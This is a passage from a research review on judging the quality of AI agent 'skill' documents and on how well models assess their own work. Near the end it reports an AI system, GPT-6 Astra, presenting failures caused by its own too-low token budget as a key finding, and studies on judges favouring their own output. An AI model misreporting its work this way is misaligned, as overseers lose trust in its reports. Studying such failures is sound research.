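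Han and colleagues tried to rule out document length as one possible explanation. They removed its direction from the scores, and most scores are only weakly related to length. A baseline that used only length still ordered 79.5% of matched pairs correctly, compared with 96.9% for SkillEval. The length-only baseline did little better than chance when comparing documents from different families of skills. Comparing a document with its own damaged copy is therefore much easier than comparing it with an unrelated document, which is what a user choosing between two skills from a marketplace has to do.

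A score based only on the document, like SkillEval's, is the same for every task, so it also can't reflect differences in how much a skill helps. Han and colleagues examined human-written skills that several SkillsBench tasks share unchanged. A skill for Excel files added almost nothing on some tasks and much more on others, a range of 66.7 points. For a planning skill, the range was only 7.4 points. These ranges are rough because each condition had three runs.

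### Ordinary skills and different judges

Skills that nobody has deliberately damaged are a better test of whether quality scores can rank sound skills. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) describe ACES, a system NVIDIA uses to evaluate skills, in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*. They collected 145 skills from company repositories and public catalogues, and a language model graded each from 0 to 10 on criteria such as clear instructions, representative examples and complete workflows. For 62 of these, they also had paired trials with and without the skill.

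The judge's grades were almost unrelated to the measured benefit, with a rank correlation of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.27 to +0.22). A separate score from about fifty fixed rules on format and wording did no better, at −0.02. The interval includes weak positive correlations but nothing near the 0.78 in SkillEval.

The two results aren't directly comparable. ACES calculates benefit as an average of six measures, and only two of them, answer accuracy and goal accuracy, concern the outcome. The others include whether the agent opened the skill and followed the expected steps. ACES also used a judge's grades, whereas SkillEval used internal vectors. The difference in samples may matter more. In the full collection, 86.2% of the skills passed the judge's quality threshold, so few were obviously bad, and a method that recognises broken skills may not help much there.

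Grades also depend on the judge. Kevin and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small in-house model each grade all 145 skills. The strictest and most lenient judges differed by about 1.5 points on the 10-point scale, though the three ranked the skills in largely the same order. A company that accepts only skills graded 7 or higher could therefore accept different ones if it changed the judge. The similar rankings are evidence of consistency but not of accuracy, because all three models may give higher grades for the same features of a text. All three are also old as of late 2026.

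### Estimates from similar skills

*SkillCT* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates a new skill's quality from a reference collection of 4,098 public skills, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. Three of the scores, including conciseness, come from fixed rules applied to the text. Four come from running models with the skill, and the other two rely on human judgment.

For a new skill, the method computes the three text scores directly. It estimates the other six from the eight most similar skills in the collection, using a measure of similarity that gives more weight to distinctive words:

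estimate = (sim₁ × u₁ + … + sim₈ × u₈) / (sim₁ + … + sim₈)

Here u is a similar skill's score on the given dimension, and sim is its similarity to the new skill. If there are only two similar skills, one with a score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 and the other with a score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3, the estimate is 0.8.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 820 skills they had removed from the collection. The correlation between estimates and full assessments averaged 0.438, compared with 0.165 for a simpler method that gives every skill its category's average. Across dimensions, it ranged from 0.245 for consistent behaviour across models to 0.670 for handling requests outside a skill's scope, and it was weak for several of them.

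More importantly, the full assessments don't measure how much a skill raises accuracy. The score for consistency across models, for example, compares whether four models consider the skill applicable, how many steps they plan and which tools they choose. A skill that led all four to the same wrong plan would score well. The method also assumes that skills with similar text tend to be similar in quality. Search tools for skills rely on a similar assumption when they rank results by relevance, and *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) points out that nobody had yet tested whether relevance predicts usefulness.

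### Using the scores to revise skills

Quality scores could still help improve skills, even if they rank them poorly. Han and colleagues tried this on SkillsBench tasks that give partial credit. Agents averaged 18.6% with the original skills. The average rose to 38.3% after a model revised the skills without seeing any scores, and to 48.1% when the model also received SkillEval's diagnosis of each skill's weak points.

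About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from revision without any scores. The diagnosis added 9.8 points, but the experiment doesn't show whether a plain list of the six properties would have worked as well as the scores. It also had no condition without a skill, so part of the gain may have come from undoing harm caused by the original skills.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeatedly revised skills to raise their SkillCT scores. Average task success with two models rose from 89.6% to 96.0%, and agents needed about 20% fewer steps. The skills changed most in completeness and in how well their descriptions matched their instructions. Since plain revision helped so much in SkillEval's experiment, part of this gain may come from revision itself rather than from the use of scores.

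### Predictions by people

Huang and colleagues describe their judge as a proxy for a human reader, but they tested no people, so their result doesn't show that a person would choose as badly as GPT-5.4 did.

Human ratings in SkillCT suggest that people can misjudge an agent's behaviour from the skill document alone. Three annotators rated 140 skills on all nine dimensions. Their average score for how well the skills handle requests outside their scope was 0.554, compared with 0.916 in the full assessment, which used models' observed responses. Annotators often treated a missing restriction as a weakness, but the models frequently turned down unsuitable requests anyway. These averages cover all 140 skills, so they don't show whether people could tell the better skills from the worse ones.

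The software engineer Dan Luu provides a closer human comparison in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* Luu had agents using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex write a program for the Zstd compression format. The 30 conditions were a plain prompt, 25 prompts with an added instruction such as "Use test-driven development", and four skills for software testing. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and mainly measured the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

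Luu recorded six predictions in advance, each with a confidence level:

| Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Test-driven development (writing tests before code) will underperform | 55% |
| Formal methods (mathematical checks of a program or model) will not outperform | 52% |
| "Make no mistakes" will not beat the plain prompt | 95% |
| The ECC testing skill, from a collection with 250,000 GitHub stars, will not outperform | 65% |
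| The official skill for Hegel, a testing library, will not outperform | 65% |
| The testing skill by the security company Trail of Bits will not outperform | 55% |

Luu counts all six predictions as correct. These confidence levels imply about four correct predictions, so Luu was either too cautious or somewhat lucky. But in five of the six, Luu predicted that something would not do especially well, and 21 of the other 29 conditions ranked below the plain prompt. Someone who expected every added instruction to fail would have done nearly as well without reading any of the skills.

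Some verdicts also required judgment. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly above the plain prompt, which Luu attributes to chance because the agents behaved the same way. Two formal tools, Kani and ACL2, also ranked above the plain prompt, although formal methods as a group did not do well. In the Trail of Bits condition, agents opened the skill in only 108 of 160 runs, so the result is weaker evidence about the skill's contents than 160 runs would otherwise provide.

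Luu's reasons were better supported for some skills than for others. Luu expected the Hegel skill to fail because it was very long and read like a tutorial. Agents reread its more than 20,000 tokens many times, and costs rose by 26% at medium effort and 41% at the higher setting, with no improvement in correctness. Luu's prediction about formal methods was also right, but for an unexpected reason. Agents used the tools so superficially that the tools could hardly have helped.

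Luu wrote the fourth skill, five short pieces of advice, in about two minutes. Luu made no formal prediction but expected it to be mediocre or bad. An acquaintance, Max Bittker, predicted that it would do well. It had the highest score of all 30 conditions, though Luu warns against reading much into the exact order.

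## The quality criteria models state and the criteria that predict accuracy

The judge in the last section received no criteria, so it had to rely on its own idea of a good skill. Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to state its criteria and compared them with criteria derived from the measured effects of skills. The derived criteria worked better for choosing between skills and for writing new ones, though they improved newly written skills only modestly. By the derived criteria, a good skill explains why agents fail, gives concrete steps and forbids harmful actions. Most of the evidence that the stated criteria do harm comes from a single result.

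### What GPT-5.4 says makes a skill good

GPT-5.4's plausibility rubric consists of seven criteria:

- clarity: the language is unambiguous
- completeness: the skill covers the full range of typical tasks
- conciseness: the text is dense, without needless words
- logical structure: the sections follow a coherent order
- formatting quality: headers, lists and code blocks appear where they help
- tone neutrality: the phrasing is professional and unbiased
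- generality: the advice applies to many tasks, not to one example

All seven criteria would also apply to instructions written for people. Five concern wording and presentation. The other two, completeness and generality, concern content, but neither covers whether the advice is correct or suits the agent's tools.

People use some of these criteria too. Li and colleagues chose the skills for SkillsBench with a 12-point scale that gives up to three points each for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. Public skills averaged 6.2 points and the benchmark's skills averaged 10.1. Because the benchmark includes only high-scoring skills, its results can't show how much clarity or completeness contributes to accuracy.

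### Criteria drawn from measured effects

For the second list, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 seventeen pairs of skills with very different effects. For each pair, the model described what the more helpful skill did better. It then repeatedly merged these descriptions until seven candidate criteria remained. They call these criteria the raw rubric.

Each candidate criterion was tested by comparing pairs of skills on that criterion alone. Its *better-rate* is the share of pairs in which the more helpful skill also gets the more favourable verdict. A criterion unrelated to how much a skill helps should have a better-rate of about 50%, ignoring ties.

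| Candidate criterion | What it rewards | Better-rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable specificity | steps that refer to the actual objects and tools | 66.0% | yes |
| Failure mechanism encoding | an explanation of why agents fail | 65.5% | yes |
| High-risk action blacklist | bans on specific harmful actions | 64.6% | yes |
| Environment and tool semantics | facts about how tools and objects behave | 63.2% | no |
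| Boundary condition coverage | advice on specific edge cases | 63.0% | no |
| Benchmark-aligned priorities | attention to what the evaluation measures | 56.2% | no |
| Strategy switching conditions | rules for when to change approach | 47.5% | no |

The top three criteria became the validated rubric. Two rejected criteria scored almost as well, with the fourth only 1.4 points behind the third. Even if each rate came from all 151 pairs in the judging test, its standard error would be about four points, so the order of the first five could easily be due to chance. The data give no clear reason to limit the rubric to three criteria and support a broader group about concrete knowledge of the task.

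GPT-5.4 proposed the last row's criterion, rules for changing approach, after seeing which skills had worked, but the criterion did no better than chance. An explanation that fits known results can still fail when tested on more pairs.

Huang and colleagues report no better-rates for the seven stated criteria. Boundary condition coverage is the criterion most similar to completeness, and its better-rate of 63.0% suggests that covering particular edge cases may help, which is a narrower aim than covering every typical task.

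### Two pairs of skills compared

The spreadsheet pair from the last section illustrates the derived criteria. Flash-Lite's skill, which helped more, warns about formulas and tells the agent to calculate the result in Python and write the value instead. GPT-5.4's skill advises the agent to "resolve the contract before coding", which rightly includes deciding whether the task calls for formulas or values, but it leaves that decision to the agent.

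Using the validated rubric, the judge credited Flash-Lite's skill with all three criteria and the other with none. But both skills advise against fixed cell positions, which Huang and colleagues name as a difference between them. The weaker skill also includes an instruction to use headers and labels instead of fixed coordinates, and lists hard-coded coordinates among its pitfalls. The skills therefore differ less than their analysis implies, mostly in their advice about formulas and about deleting rows from the bottom up.

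The household pair is less clear. GPT-5.4 gained 7.5 points from a skill written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.5 from one it wrote itself. Gemini's skill contains instructions to look inside closed containers, use the exact name of the requested object, and follow a fixed sequence: find the object, pick it up, clean or heat it if necessary, carry it to its destination and put it down. GPT-5.4's skill contains advice to find the current bottleneck and work backwards from the goal, along with practical advice such as recording which places have been searched.

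Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the second skill's abstract advice. But the judge credited both skills with actionable specificity and an account of failures, and distinguished them only by the ban on harmful actions. The criteria are evidently open to interpretation, even for a pair of skills chosen to illustrate them.

None of the three criteria tests whether a claim is true. A skill with the opposite warning, that computed values fail and only formulas pass, could meet all three equally well. The advice to write values is correct for this test environment, but a person who wants a workbook that updates itself may need formulas. A judge who reads only the skill's text can't tell which warning applies.

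### The criteria as a guide for judging

Huang and colleagues then repeated the test with 151 pairs. This time GPT-5.4 scored both skills on the three validated criteria and combined the scores into a choice. Its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 73.8%. It also chose correctly in most pairs with a gap of at least 5 points, where it had previously been right only 15.8% of the time. (No whole number of correct choices out of 151 gives 73.8%, so ties may have counted as half.)

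A gain of 27 points on the same pairs is too large to dismiss as random variation in the votes. GPT-5.4 can clearly recognise features that went with higher effects in this experiment, once it is told which ones to look for. It's less clear how well the criteria would work on new skills, because Huang and colleagues derived them from the same table of effects they used to test the judge. The 17 pairs used to find the criteria probably overlap heavily with the 19 large-gap pairs in the test.

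Judgments based on the criteria may also partly reflect the style of particular extractors. A simple rule that ignores the text of the skills shows how much this could matter. Within each of the three task sets that probably supplied the pairs, the rule ranks the five extractors by their average effect and always chooses the skill by the higher-ranked one. In the published table, it is right in 109 of 153 pairs, or 71%.

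The rule has an unfair advantage because its rankings come from the same results it predicts. But it shows that a judge could score above 70% here by favouring the writing style of whichever models happened to do well. A fairer test would derive the criteria from some extractors and task sets and apply them to others.

There is also no comparison with a judge guided by the seven stated criteria. Scoring two documents on any fixed list may produce a more careful choice than naming a favourite, so the reported gain does not separate the effect of using a list from the effect of using these particular criteria.

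### The criteria as a guide for writing

To test the criteria in skill writing, Huang and colleagues added them to two of the extractor's prompts, one for taking notes on each attempt and one for composing the final skill. They call this addition a meta-skill, a skill for writing skills. For comparison, they added the plausibility rubric to the same two prompts. The experiment covered three targets on three task sets, or nine cells. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the change from the original prompt in brackets.

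| Task set | Target | No skill | Original prompt | With stated criteria | With validated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4 | 68.7 | 75.1 | 74.1 (−1.0) | 76.1 (+1.0) |
| ALFWorld | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6 | 88.3 | 87.8 (−0.5) | 88.8 (+0.5) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-35B | 57.2 | 53.7 | 53.5 (−0.2) | 54.1 (+0.4) |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 | 37.2 | 46.2 | 40.2 (−6.0) | 48.5 (+2.3) |
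| SpreadsheetBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.5 | 33.2 | 34.3 (+1.2) | 36.8 (+3.6) |
| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen3.5-35B | 23.8 | 29.3 | 31.5 (+2.2) | 33.0 (+3.7) |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 68.6 (−1.1) | 70.1 (+0.4) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.5 | 69.3 | 71.0 (+1.6) | 70.6 (+1.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B | 52.9 | 55.0 | 53.5 (−1.5) | 55.9 (+0.9) |

The validated criteria raised accuracy in all nine cells, by 1.55 points on average. If the criteria made no difference, all nine cells would improve by chance in about one experiment in 500. This consistency is better evidence than any single gain. The published percentages are consistent with about 400 runs per condition on the household tasks and 750 on software repair, so the smallest gains are only two or three extra successes. The three spreadsheet cells account for over two-thirds of the total improvement,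 and the average gain in the other six is about 0.7 points.

The stated criteria lowered accuracy in six of the nine cells, and by 0.59 points on average. The whole average loss comes from GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets, where accuracy fell by 6.00 points. In the other eight cells, accuracy rose by an average of 0.08 points. Six or more losses out of nine would occur by chance about one time in four. The experiment therefore gives little reason to believe that the stated criteria generally make skills worse, though they didn't make them better either.

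The large loss may still be real. Of the targets, GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets gained the most from advice about this particular environment, so it would lose the most if an extractor replaced that advice with general principles. Confirming this would require comparing the text of the two skills.

Compared with using no skill, the skills raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points with the stated criteria, 2.2 with the original prompt, and 3.8 with the validated criteria.

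Better guidance did not remove negative transfer. In the household tasks, Qwen3.5-35B remained 3.1 points below its score without a skill. On spreadsheets, Gemini 3.1 Pro remained 0.8 points below its score without a skill, but its baseline in the main experiment was lower (35.8%), and against that baseline it would have gained 0.9 points.

A single extractor probably wrote every skill in this comparison, since the scores for the original prompt match those of GPT-5.4-mini's skills in the main experiment. On the project's website, Huang and colleagues nevertheless call the improvement consistent across extractors. The comparison also appears to use one skill per cell and prompt, so it's unclear how much a second skill from the same prompt would have differed.

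### What the original prompt already asked for

The original prompt already included instructions to prefer broad patterns, avoid platitudes and write a dense, clearly structured document. A separate prompt for merging notes included an instruction to raise the level of abstraction. Adding criteria for conciseness, logical structure and generality therefore mostly repeated existing instructions. The test measures the effect of giving an extractor more of this advice, so it doesn't show what would happen without any.

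The validated criteria call for steps that refer to real objects and tools, whereas the original prompt bans task-specific details. Some of the criteria's benefit may come from offsetting this ban. If so, they would add less to a prompt that allowed concrete detail from the start.

Generality may still be useful in some respects. The earthquake skill described earlier failed because it hard-coded the Pacific plate, which was specific to one instance of the task. Flash-Lite's warning about formulas is specific to the spreadsheet environment, so it applies to many spreadsheet tasks. A prompt could encourage details about the environment without encouraging details about a single instance, but neither rubric distinguishes between them.

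Huang and colleagues tested each rubric only as a whole, so their results can't show that clarity is useless, that a neutral tone lowers accuracy, or which of the three validated criteria matters most. Clear wording could well help an agent follow a concrete warning, even if it doesn't improve a document that contains no useful warning.

### Layout

Formatting is the only stated criterion that Huang and colleagues tested separately. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the strongest extractor's spreadsheet skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and ordinary prose. A check confirmed that each version kept the content. Six target models then used each version in three rounds of tests.

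The analysis used a Friedman test, which ranks the four versions on each task and checks whether some consistently rank higher. Layout had no significant effect for any target (*p* from 0.345 to 0.983). Replacing the skill with one by another extractor did have a significant effect for five of the six targets (*p* of 0.003 or less). The sixth, Qwen3.5-9B, showed no clear response to either change.

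Huang and colleagues also divided the spread between versions by the spread between repeated rounds of the same version. A ratio below 1 means that results varied less between versions than between rounds of the same version. The ratios ranged from 0.11 to 0.77 for layout changes. For extractor changes, they ranged from 1.31 to 4.53 in the five targets with a significant effect.

This is good evidence that the choice between bullets and prose matters little. But the experiment covered only one skill and one kind of work, and all four versions were tidy. A jumbled document might do worse. The harness also placed the text directly in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether formatting makes an agent more likely to find or open a skill.

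### Length and number of skills

SkillsBench offers some evidence on conciseness and completeness. Li and colleagues grouped its 87 tasks by the number of skills supplied and, separately, by the total length of the skills' SKILL.md files, and averaged the results over all 18 model-harness configurations.

| Group | Tasks | No skill | Curated skills | Skill effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | +18.0 |
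| Two or three skills | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | +19.0 |
| Four or more skills | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | +10.1 |
| Shortest quarter | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | +19.0 |
| Second quarter | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | +21.5 |
| Longer half, except the longest 5% | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | +14.5 |
| Longest 5% | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | +0.7 |

Taken at face value, these figures favor conciseness over completeness. Agents gained almost nothing on the tasks with the longest documentation, and they gained about half as much on tasks with four or more skills as on the others. But the group with the longest documentation has only five tasks, so one or two unusual ones could account for its result.

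The groups also contain different tasks. A task may come with long documents because it is complicated, and an agent might gain little from a short document on the same task. The results for the middle groups also changed between versions of SkillsBench. In the first version, the second-longest category had the largest benefit (+18.8 points) and the standard category had +10.1, but in the current version, standard documents have the largest benefit. Only the poor result for the longest documents appears in both versions (−2.9 points in the first).

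A better test would shorten the same skill and leave the task unchanged. Huang's data-science experiment did this, but the full skill had no measurable benefit, so the result can't show how much useful material an author can safely cut.

The result for four or more skills may reflect coordination as much as quantity. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* kept the skills the same on 41 SkillsBench tasks and changed only the instructions for combining them. Agents received either no plan, an order in which to use the skills, a list of stages with goals, or a dependency plan that specified which files or results each step needed and what it had to pass on.

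The dependency plan raised pass rates by 6.5 to 11.4 points compared with no plan, depending on the model and harness. On the 11 tasks with five or six skills, the gain was 21 to 27 points. One task required an agent to read receipts and enter their dates and totals in a workbook. GPT-5.5 in Codex failed all nine attempts under the three other arrangements and passed all three attempts with the dependency plan. In one successful run, it checked the extracted fields against the saved text of the receipts, corrected the fields and rebuilt the workbook.

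People who had read the tasks and skills made these plans, so part of the gain may come from extra human guidance. Still, a large set of skills can be much more useful when an agent knows how they fit together. The result also suggests that logical structure may matter in the workflow, even though a document's visual layout had no detectable effect.

### Other criteria drawn from outcomes

Li and colleagues examined the ten SkillsBench tasks with the largest gains, which averaged 67 points. They identified five authoring patterns:

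- Include a script with tested default settings instead of only describing a method.
- Name the standard data source and any quirks in reading it.
- Give the exact file format that the result must have.
- State the condition that a correct solution must satisfy.
- Write a description specific enough for the agent to recognise the task at once.

Four of the five supply concrete task knowledge, which agrees with the SkillLens criteria. The third and fourth can go as far as disclosing grading rules. The evidence is one-sided because Li and colleagues looked for patterns among the most successful tasks but didn't check how often the same patterns occur in skills that didn't help.

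For tasks where skills lowered accuracy, Li and colleagues recommend marking optional steps, offering a quick route, stating when the skill does not apply, and giving the agent a fallback if its main tool fails. Average losses on these tasks were small, between 1.9 and 7.4 points. These recommendations qualify the case for specificity, because a detailed procedure can hinder an agent that has an easier way to complete the task.

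*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* more directly compares a model's ranking of skills with how well agents perform using them. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked public skills by relevance for 23 tasks, and the researchers ran agents with the top five for each task. In 16 of 69 combinations of task and agent, at least one lower-ranked skill did better than the top-ranked one.

The same model then broke each task and skill into basic operations, such as removing incomplete rows or converting a unit. For each operation the task required, it judged whether the skill gave full support (1 point), partial support (0.5), no support (0) or conflicting advice (−1). The skill's score is the average:

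score = (full + 0.5 × partial − conflicting) / operations required

If a task requires five operations and a skill fully supports three, partly supports one and conflicts with one, the skill's score is (3 + 0.5 − 1) / 5 = 0.5.

One task involved laboratory measurements in inconsistent units. The first ranking rated a medical unit converter as the most relevant skill, but the converter worked only if the agent already knew the original units. A skill for cleaning clinical data ranked second, although it also covered incomplete records and the normal ranges that help identify a wrong unit. The operation score ranked the data-cleaning skill first.

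Choosing by this score raised the pass rate of the top choice by 4.35 points for two agents and 5.80 for the third. With 23 tasks and three runs each, that is three more successes for each of the first two agents and four more for the third. The researchers devised the method after looking at results on the same tasks, and they acknowledge that it needs to be tested on others. The result is promising, but the evidence for it is no stronger than the evidence for the guided judge in SkillLens. In both cases, a model made better choices when it answered narrow questions about what a skill contained instead of giving an overall opinion.

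The same researchers derived 17 authoring practices by comparing skills, trajectories and final files. Some resemble the validated rubric, such as explaining how to diagnose a failure and giving executable instructions for a script. Others go beyond it, such as specifying which changes invalidate an earlier check and keeping the agent from relaxing a justified requirement just to get past an error.

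A skill that followed all 17 practices could be very long, which would conflict with the SkillsBench figures on length. The researchers say that each practice applies only where relevant, and that their comparisons show associations between practices and outcomes. They call for controlled experiments that change one practice at a time.

SkillEval partly supports advice about failures. When a model revised skills using Han and colleagues' diagnosis, the average failure-awareness score rose from 0.91 to 1.42, the largest increase of any property. The specificity score hardly changed. But the revisions changed several properties at once, and SkillEval's scores for other properties tracked skill effects about as well, so the results don't favor the three criteria that Huang and colleagues kept over other properties.

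## What research on self-assessment says about models judging their own work

Researchers had studied how well models judge themselves for several years before agent skills existed. Their work covers four abilities: estimating the chance of success, reporting on internal states, correcting mistakes without outside help, and comparing one's own output fairly with someone else's. Agents tend to be overconfident, and models often prefer their own output. Results on introspection and unaided correction are more mixed. Judging a skill draws on these abilities but also requires predicting how a text will change an agent's behaviour. In the most direct test of such predictions, strong models did much better than chance, but the changes were large and the models could see the target's earlier behaviour.

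### Confidence

A model's stated confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the model's success rate, so that tasks given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. It has good *discrimination* if it is higher for successes than for failures. An agent that passes 40 of 100 tasks and predicts 40% for each is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish the tasks it passes from those it fails. If it instead predicted 90% before every success and 80% before every failure, it would discriminate perfectly but be badly overconfident.

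Early results were encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. An agent's task is harder to forecast because success depends on many later steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the ideal confidence at step *t* as

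c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t)

Here h_t is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and Y is 1 if it eventually solves the task. The definition doesn't depend on whether the current step is correct, because there are usually many valid ways to solve a long task.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell their successes from their failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. After seeing records of their own failures, some models lowered their estimates and made better decisions about which tasks to take on, but others did not adjust.

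In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that reviewed its finished work predicted a 77% success rate, but the true rate was 22%. Estimates made before the run tended to distinguish successes from failures better than these later reviews, even though the agent had less information. An adversarial prompt reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the poor decisions came from poor estimates. Similarly, an agent could load a skill it wrote because it overrates the skill, and do worse as a result, or leave a useful skill unopened because it overrates its unaided ability.

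### Introspection

A person can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies this idea to language models, counting a correct self-report as introspection only if it depends on internal information that an outside observer lacks.

Some reports that look introspective fail this standard. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model, after writing a sentence, could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. In later tests, its answer followed the style of the sentence. When the prompt called for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, a guess that anyone reading the sentence could have made.

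*Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) introduced a comparison that many later studies use. The researchers fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model predicted the first's, which the researchers took as evidence of privileged access.

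*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models can differ in training data and built-in tendencies, so one may predict better for reasons unrelated to introspection. Its own test, which uses no fine-tuning, compares a model's answers to direct questions about language with the probabilities the model assigns to the words themselves. If the model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, but the study found that they did not.

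Later work has not settled the dispute. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts, but does not take it as proof that they observe their own processing. It also describes a simpler explanation, which is that a model is better at predicting models similar to it, and it is most similar to itself.

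*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews a more favourable experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices according to randomly set weights. The models could report their weights in a separate session. Ordinary models could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense doesn't explain the reports. But the models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves during fine-tuning, without monitoring how they choose. In the paper's own experiments, a simple statistical predictor given only the numerical form of the input text matched the models' self-reports, so those reports needn't have come from anything hidden inside the model.

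### Correcting one's own work

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Jie Huang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SkillLens, asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. Accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. The researchers also pointed out that some earlier gains came from experiments that used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising.

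The title is now too strong as a general statement. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports sizeable gains with and without outside resources, though the gains were steadier with them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that some leading models still struggle to correct themselves unaided, and surveys methods that train them to do it, often using answers that a program can check. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), longer reasoning during self-correction was associated with lower accuracy among the small models tested.

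Whether a model can catch its own mistake probably depends largely on whether the mistake is visible in the text. An arithmetic slip often leaves a contradiction that the model can notice when it rereads its work. But in the invoice example, the advice to write formulas would still look sensible on rereading, even though it makes the agent fail.

Outside evidence would expose that error, but a model still has to interpret the evidence correctly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for the research group Epoch AI. Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. An extractor could make the same mistake with trajectories, for instance by turning a time limit in the harness into advice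 about the task.

Models don't always fully correct their mistakes, even with good feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models received high-quality feedback over several rounds, but their accuracy still levelled off below what they could in theory have reached.

### Preference for one's own output

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models acting as judges scored their own summaries higher than those by other models or people, and that this preference was related to how well they recognised their own text. A model may also score its own work higher because the work is better, and researchers have since looked for ways to separate bias from real differences in quality.

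*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by taking the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracting a reference score that represents the answer's true quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) instead compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers an equally poor answer by a model of similar ability. Judges make more random errors on hard questions, so only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

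Even with such controls, the results conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. The judges didn't know who had written what. Telling them reduced the bias by about 8%, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden, and a small preference for others' work remained. Labels alone also changed the scores, with judges giving more credit to choices labeled "self" and less to those labeled "other", regardless of who had made them.

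The tasks may explain the disagreement. Chae and colleagues had models judge selections instead of generated text, which removed most stylistic clues, while the medical judges read full answers. A skill is also a written document, so the medical study is probably the closer comparison. The label effect might also apply when an agent sees its own skill in a folder of self-written skills.

More capable models don't seem to be less biased toward their own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that more advanced models were no fairer to others' work and could be less fair. This matters for skills because an agent that rewrites an expert's skill has to choose between its own version and the expert's.

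A model acting as a judge may favor related models as well as itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that found judges preferred models from the same family or with similar behaviour. These findings make it more plausible that GPT-5.4 preferred skills written by GPT models in the SkillLens test, but they can't confirm it.

### What a judgment about a skill requires

A forecast of the skill effect combines two estimates, one of accuracy with the skill and one of accuracy without it. Call the true accuracies p₁ and p₀, and the errors in the model's estimates e₁ and e₀. Then

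forecast = (p₁ + e₁) − (p₀ + e₀) = Δ + (e₁ − e₀)

Suppose a skill raises accuracy from 40% to 50%. A model that predicts 70% without the skill and 80% with it is overconfident by 30 points both times, but it correctly predicts the 10-point gain. A model that predicts 45% and 75% is less overconfident on average, but it predicts a 30-point gain.

An overconfident model can therefore still judge skills well, unless a skill raises its confidence by more than it raises its accuracy. A fluent document full of sensible advice might do this, particularly to the model that wrote it, but none of the confidence studies above gave agents skills. A researcher could test for the effect by asking the model to estimate its chance of success before each run, with and without the skill.

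Choosing between two skills for the same agent is simpler because the model only has to rank them. It doesn't need to estimate the agent's accuracy without a skill, which is the same for both. But its errors must be smaller than the difference in accuracy between the skills, which was small in most of the SkillLens pairs.

Introspection could help only if the model judging a skill is also the one that will use it, or at least resembles it. Even then, introspection would not be enough, because the result also depends on the environment. A model could predict exactly how it would follow the advice to write formulas, but that prediction would not reveal that the verifier reads stored values. Introspection might be more useful for the narrower purpose of helping an author find the parts of a draft that repeat what the model already does.

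The four bodies of research also differ in how much support they have from experiments with skills:

| Ability | Its use in judging skills | Evidence from skills themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating success | forecasting accuracy with and without the skill | none in these studies, so the link is by analogy |
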